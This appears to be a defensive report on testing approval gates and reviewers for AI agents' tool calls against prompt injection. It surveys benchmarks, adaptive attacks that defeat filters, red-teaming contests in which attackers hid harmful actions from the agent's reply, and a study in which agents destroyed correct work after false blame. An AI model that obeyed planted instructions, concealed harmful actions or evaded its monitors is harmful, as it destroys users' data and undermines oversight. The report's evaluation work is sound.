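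A system that requires two approvers should also check whether the reviewer is related to the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and *Pramana* (2026) cites evidence that a judge favours the output of a model with which it shares a lineage. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends discounting agreement between judges that share a failure mode. Giving the reviewers different information may help more than using models from different vendors, because two models that read the same misleading command have the same reason to allow it. One reviewer could see the command and the user's request, and the other could see the preview and the company's ownership records.

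### Evidence from agents

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours the previous December by deleting and recreating an environment. According to the newspaper, the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role rather than the AI, and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production. It has published no measurements of the effect. Railway responded to the PocketOS deletion by adding a delay, which protects customers who have no colleague to ask.

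Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares one approver with two for an agent's tool calls. Jing's experiment comes closest. Jing's system divides the work between a planner that proposes actions, a gate that applies 17 written rules, an executor that runs what the gate allows and an auditor that reviews the log. In a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when actions ran directly and 7.7% with the full system. Without the operating system's sandbox, the figure was 30.8%, so separating the roles doesn't explain the whole improvement. The full system also denied 11.1% of harmless tasks.

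The gate in that experiment is ordinary code, so the results don't measure how well two people or two models would judge the same call. Jing also left out colluding agents, although collusion would be the most likely way for a two-person rule among agents to fail. The full system's figures rely partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. When he ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall rate was almost the same, at 7.6%, but many individual cases had different results.

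A proper trial would randomly assign requests to one approver or two, keep harmful calls rare, and hide each approver's answer from the other. It would have to measure missed harmful calls, false refusals and waiting time. It would also need many requests. If one call in 100 is harmful and a single approver misses half of the harmful calls, 10,000 requests split evenly between the two groups would include only 100 harmful calls, and the single-approver group would miss about 25.

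## Testing the gates against adversarial prompting

Such a trial would show how well approvers catch the agent's ordinary mistakes. An outsider who can write to the storage-cleanup mailbox is harder to guard against, because he can try one wording after another and reuse any that gets a volume deleted. To find out whether its gates would stop him, the company has to attack its own agent before he does.

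### What to count

The company can copy its staging account, fill it with 40 dummy volumes and let testers write to a copy of the mailbox. The test needs five things:

1. A forbidden effect, fixed in advance. Here, the provider deletes a volume that its registered owner hasn't released, or makes it unavailable.
2. A program that looks for this effect after each run by comparing the provider's list of volumes with the earlier one.
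3. The same cleanup tasks without any attack, to show how much useful work the gate prevents. A gate that refuses every call also stops every attack.
4. An attacker who learns whether each attempt worked and can then change the text.
5. The same attacks with the gate switched off, because the model may resist them without any help.

The program shouldn't rely on what the agent writes. An agent may call a message suspicious after deleting the volume, or report a deletion that the provider refused. The log should also record harmful calls that the gate blocked, since these show how often the company's safety depended on the gate alone.

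*CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents from the British government's AI Security Institute, follows much of this design. It runs the agent in a container with no network access and plants fake secrets, so an attack can do no real damage. An April 2026 version had 35 samples with planted instructions and ten without, and produced no false alarms. But with only ten harmless tasks, a defence that wrongly interfered with one task in five would still produce no false alarms about 11% of the time.

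### AgentDojo

Researchers tested Progent, FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has been the usual benchmark for planted instructions since 2024. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals for four simulated environments. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill, for instance, while the attacker wants it to send money to his own account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The benchmark reports three numbers:

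- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- the attack success rate, the share in which the attacker reaches his goal.

Ordinary code scores each case by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

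In 2024, the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. Adding a detector for planted instructions cut the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones couldn't carry out the attacker's goal even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of capability as well as resistance to attacks, which is another reason to report the completion rate without attacks beside it.

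Some newer models resist the benchmark's built-in attack almost completely. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Even a gate that does nothing would therefore score well against this attack on that model.

Results on the same benchmark can vary widely with the attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of multi-agent CaMeL, which used AgentDojo's tasks. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used the benchmark's 27 attacker goals but introduced the hostile text while the agent was planning, and reports that 50.7% of attacks on the same model succeeded. The paper's defence cut the rate to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, but 47.3% of attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded. The defence acts on a safety flag that the model has to write, and Grok-4 rarely wrote one that the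 software could read on banking and travel tasks.

Testers can save time by replaying recorded runs and working out which calls a gate would have blocked. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses this method to estimate that its audit would cut the attack success rate on a GPT-4o agent to 2.0%. The rate was 6.5% in complete runs with AgentDojo's built-in tool filter, in which a model selects the tools a task needs. The researchers don't claim their audit is better than the filter, because a recording can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. The agent might find another route to the harmful effect, or another way to finish the user's task.

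### Attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues did not intend AgentDojo to be a fixed set of attacks, and they warned that a defence can easily block one known attack without being robust. Many later papers still tested defences only against the attacks included in the benchmark.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. These are the results for planted instructions in four groups of defences:

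| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording that reminds the model of the user's task | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model that filters suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that shows whether tool output caused a call | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

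Most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, as few as 1% of attempts succeeded against the prompting defences when Nasr and colleagues tested them, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. These figures were accurate for those attacks, but the attacks weren't designed to beat the defence being tested. A filter can block them by learning to recognise familiar strings, without learning what makes the strings harmful.

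On a subset of the scenarios, automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that relies only on automated testing may therefore miss attacks that a patient person would find.

The attackers had large computing budgets, and some of the automated ones could see a filter's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. More importantly for the volume agent, none of the 12 defences limits which tools the agent may use or where an argument may come from. The 90% figure is a reason to distrust filters and prompts, but it isn't evidence against a rule in code that forbids deleting snapshots.

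Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of defence against the same adaptive attacker. Their software has a language model write a planted text, learn whether it worked and revise it, for six rounds per target. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rates on AgentDojo were:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
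| Protect AI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, a plan drawn from the user's request, with a model checking for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 52.4% to 7.7% and lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. The strong filters, PIGuard and Protect AI, reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

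The three published attack success rates for PIGuard are 0% for a fixed attack, 28% for an attack revised over six rounds, and 71% for a search that could see the filter's score. The tests also used different agents, so the attacker's resources may not explain the whole increase. Anyone quoting one of these rates should still say what the attacker was allowed to do.

The success of an attack also depends on how much the user's request leaves open, and Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on that basis. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request named the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. An attacker who controls such a document doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction to an AI system, because the user has already agreed to follow it. With Progent, DRIFT and another system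 that limits where arguments come from, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every type of request.

The mailbox task lies between these extremes because the engineer names the action but the messages supply the volumes. *ActGov* (2026) explains that the AgentDyn benchmark is hard for policy-based gates for the same reason, since its legitimate tasks take their targets from outside content that also contains attacks. The company can reduce the risk by having the engineer copy the released identifiers into her request.

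Few people have attacked gates that enforce written policies. *guardscope* (2026) counts a single published adaptive test, in which Progent withstood one attack template. Ma and colleagues ran another, which is stronger because the attacker could revise the text. However, it allowed only six rounds, and its main results come from small or older models.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run large competitions in which people try to make agents misbehave. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge took place in March and April 2025, with prizes of more than $170,000. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

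Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for typing to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers then collected successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries at each.

A second competition, held in late 2025, tested only planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call.

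Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was higher for agents that call tools (4.8%) than for coding agents (2.5%). These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attack counted as a success only if it also stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and the attack stayed hidden in only about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to guarding a storage volume, since the data is gone whether or not the agent mentions it.

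Even a 0.5% success rate offers little assurance against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 139 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the chance depended heavily on the scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and never in the other 24.

Attackers in the contest could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which call to aim for, unlike an outsider writing to the company's mailbox. The organisers therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for a single-turn attack and warn against reading them as a measure of real products' security. Both competitions also mainly measured how well models resist, so the results show how often a gate would be needed but not how reliably it would stop attacks.

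*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition up to August 2026, with data destruction among the attackers' goals. It also describes a three-week public contest to attack production agent harnesses, which is closer to the test a company needs.

### Guarded agents in 2026

Trajectory Labs has since tested both Auto mode and Auto-review against the same set of attacks. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in August 2026. Each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

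| Agent | Success rate without the gate | Success rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the gate had almost nothing left to stop. An average of 0.09% over three models corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex result is better evidence that a gate can help, because successes fell from 137 to 42 among the same 720 attempts. Part of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which Codex's Full Access mode also removes.

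The comparison between the two companies is weaker still. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the tested models. This could have favoured OpenAI, because attacks tuned to one Claude model might work better on its relatives, or Anthropic, which might have trained its newer models to resist that kind of attack. In the late-2025 competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the others, so attacks developed on a strong model can be especially dangerous to different ones. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

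#### How much 0 of 720 proves

A run of failures can't show that an attack will never work. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720 this gives about 0.4%. But the 720 runs were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and an attack that fails once will often fail the other nine times for the same reason. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%.

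The true limit probably lies between the two. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had once worked against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although only a small share of all attempts had originally succeeded. Repeated runs of one attack are therefore far from independent. To learn more about a gate's weaknesses, a company should add new scenarios before it adds more repetitions.

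Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which nobody had optimised against auto mode. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. The 80% is one researcher's claim about one attack, not an average rate, but an attacker needs only one method that works. The claim is compatible with the evaluation's result of 0 of 720 because the evaluation sampled methods designed for something else.

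#### Hardening a reviewer

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode's reviewer more directly during a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. This method tests the reviewer alone, because nobody first has to trick the agent into proposing a harmful call. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks along with advice, and Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the code and who could see it.

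Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic had done more than patch the known cases, but it doesn't show how the new version would perform against someone who studied it for new weaknesses. The newly missed attacks are a reason to rerun old tests after every change to a reviewer.

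The 7% isn't comparable with the rates from Trajectory Labs. An attack on a whole agent has to deceive the model and get past the gate. An attacker who can revise their text will look for wording that does both.

### Agents under false accusation

An attacker can prompt a deletion without asking for one, by blaming the agent for a problem and letting it choose a destructive remedy. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work in front of it and then receives a false complaint about that work. The facts that would disprove the complaint are on a system the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

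In one task, a manager blames a website fault on an approved security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that removing the setting would disable the site's encrypted connections, but removed the setting anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked for someone to check with the certificate provider.

The researchers measured damage by replaying a fixed set of events afterwards, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counting the failures. Among 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol did damage in 48.2% of its runs. Stronger models often found the evidence supporting their work and then acted against that evidence, so an agent's correct explanation does not prove that its next call will be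 safe.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule that the agent must have new, checkable evidence before it reverses finished work | 13.2% |
| A gate that holds irreversible calls until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the transcript suggests that the agent has accepted false blame or ignored evidence | 10.8% |

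The gate on irreversible calls cut over-correction by about 72%. The agents still accepted the blame in more runs than under the written rule, but the gate acts on the call, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent accepts the blame.

The written rule did almost as well, which is surprising for a constraint that exists only in the prompt. But the accusations were fixed before the test, and nobody revised them to defeat the rule. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, it would be unwise to expect the rule to hold against an attacker who revised the accusations.

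Every complaint in the benchmark was false, so a gate that blocked all changes would have scored perfectly. The study can't show how often these safeguards would delay a necessary repair after a justified complaint. A company should add justified complaints to its own test before it adopts the gate.

### What hostile text can change

The table assumes that each gate works as designed and that the agent has no other route to the provider. Attackers will look for cases where either assumption fails.

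| Gate | What hostile text can change | What it can't change | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld tools and deny rules | Which permitted calls the agent makes | Whether a forbidden call runs | Strong for fixed rules in code; attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time when a model chose the tools |
| Typed arguments | Which valid value the agent writes | Which values are valid | Strong for the format, none for the choice of target |
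| Contracts | Which qualifying volume the agent picks | Facts that trusted software looks up itself | Limited: Agent-C allowed no harm in hostile retail scenarios, but there were only 17 |
| Limits on where arguments come from | Values from sources that the policy trusts | The recorded origin of a value | The strongest from adaptive tests, though mainly on older models |
| Previews and staged changes | What the agent tries to do | Effects that trusted software records | Weak: the tests used accidents and fixed attacks |
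| Approval by a person | The agent's explanation, the number of requests and the person's judgement | The call after approval, with effect binding | Strong for binding; people refused between 14% and 76% of harmful requests |
| Review by a model | Which calls the reviewer sees, and sometimes its decision | Nothing with certainty | Mixed: 0 of 720 attacks built for another target succeeded, but Rehberger claims 80% for one built for auto mode |
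| A hold on irreversible calls | Whether the agent believes a false claim | The requirement for evidence or confirmation | One study, by Mao and colleagues, without an adaptive attacker |
| Two approvers | What both approvers read | The need for a second approval | No published trial with two people |
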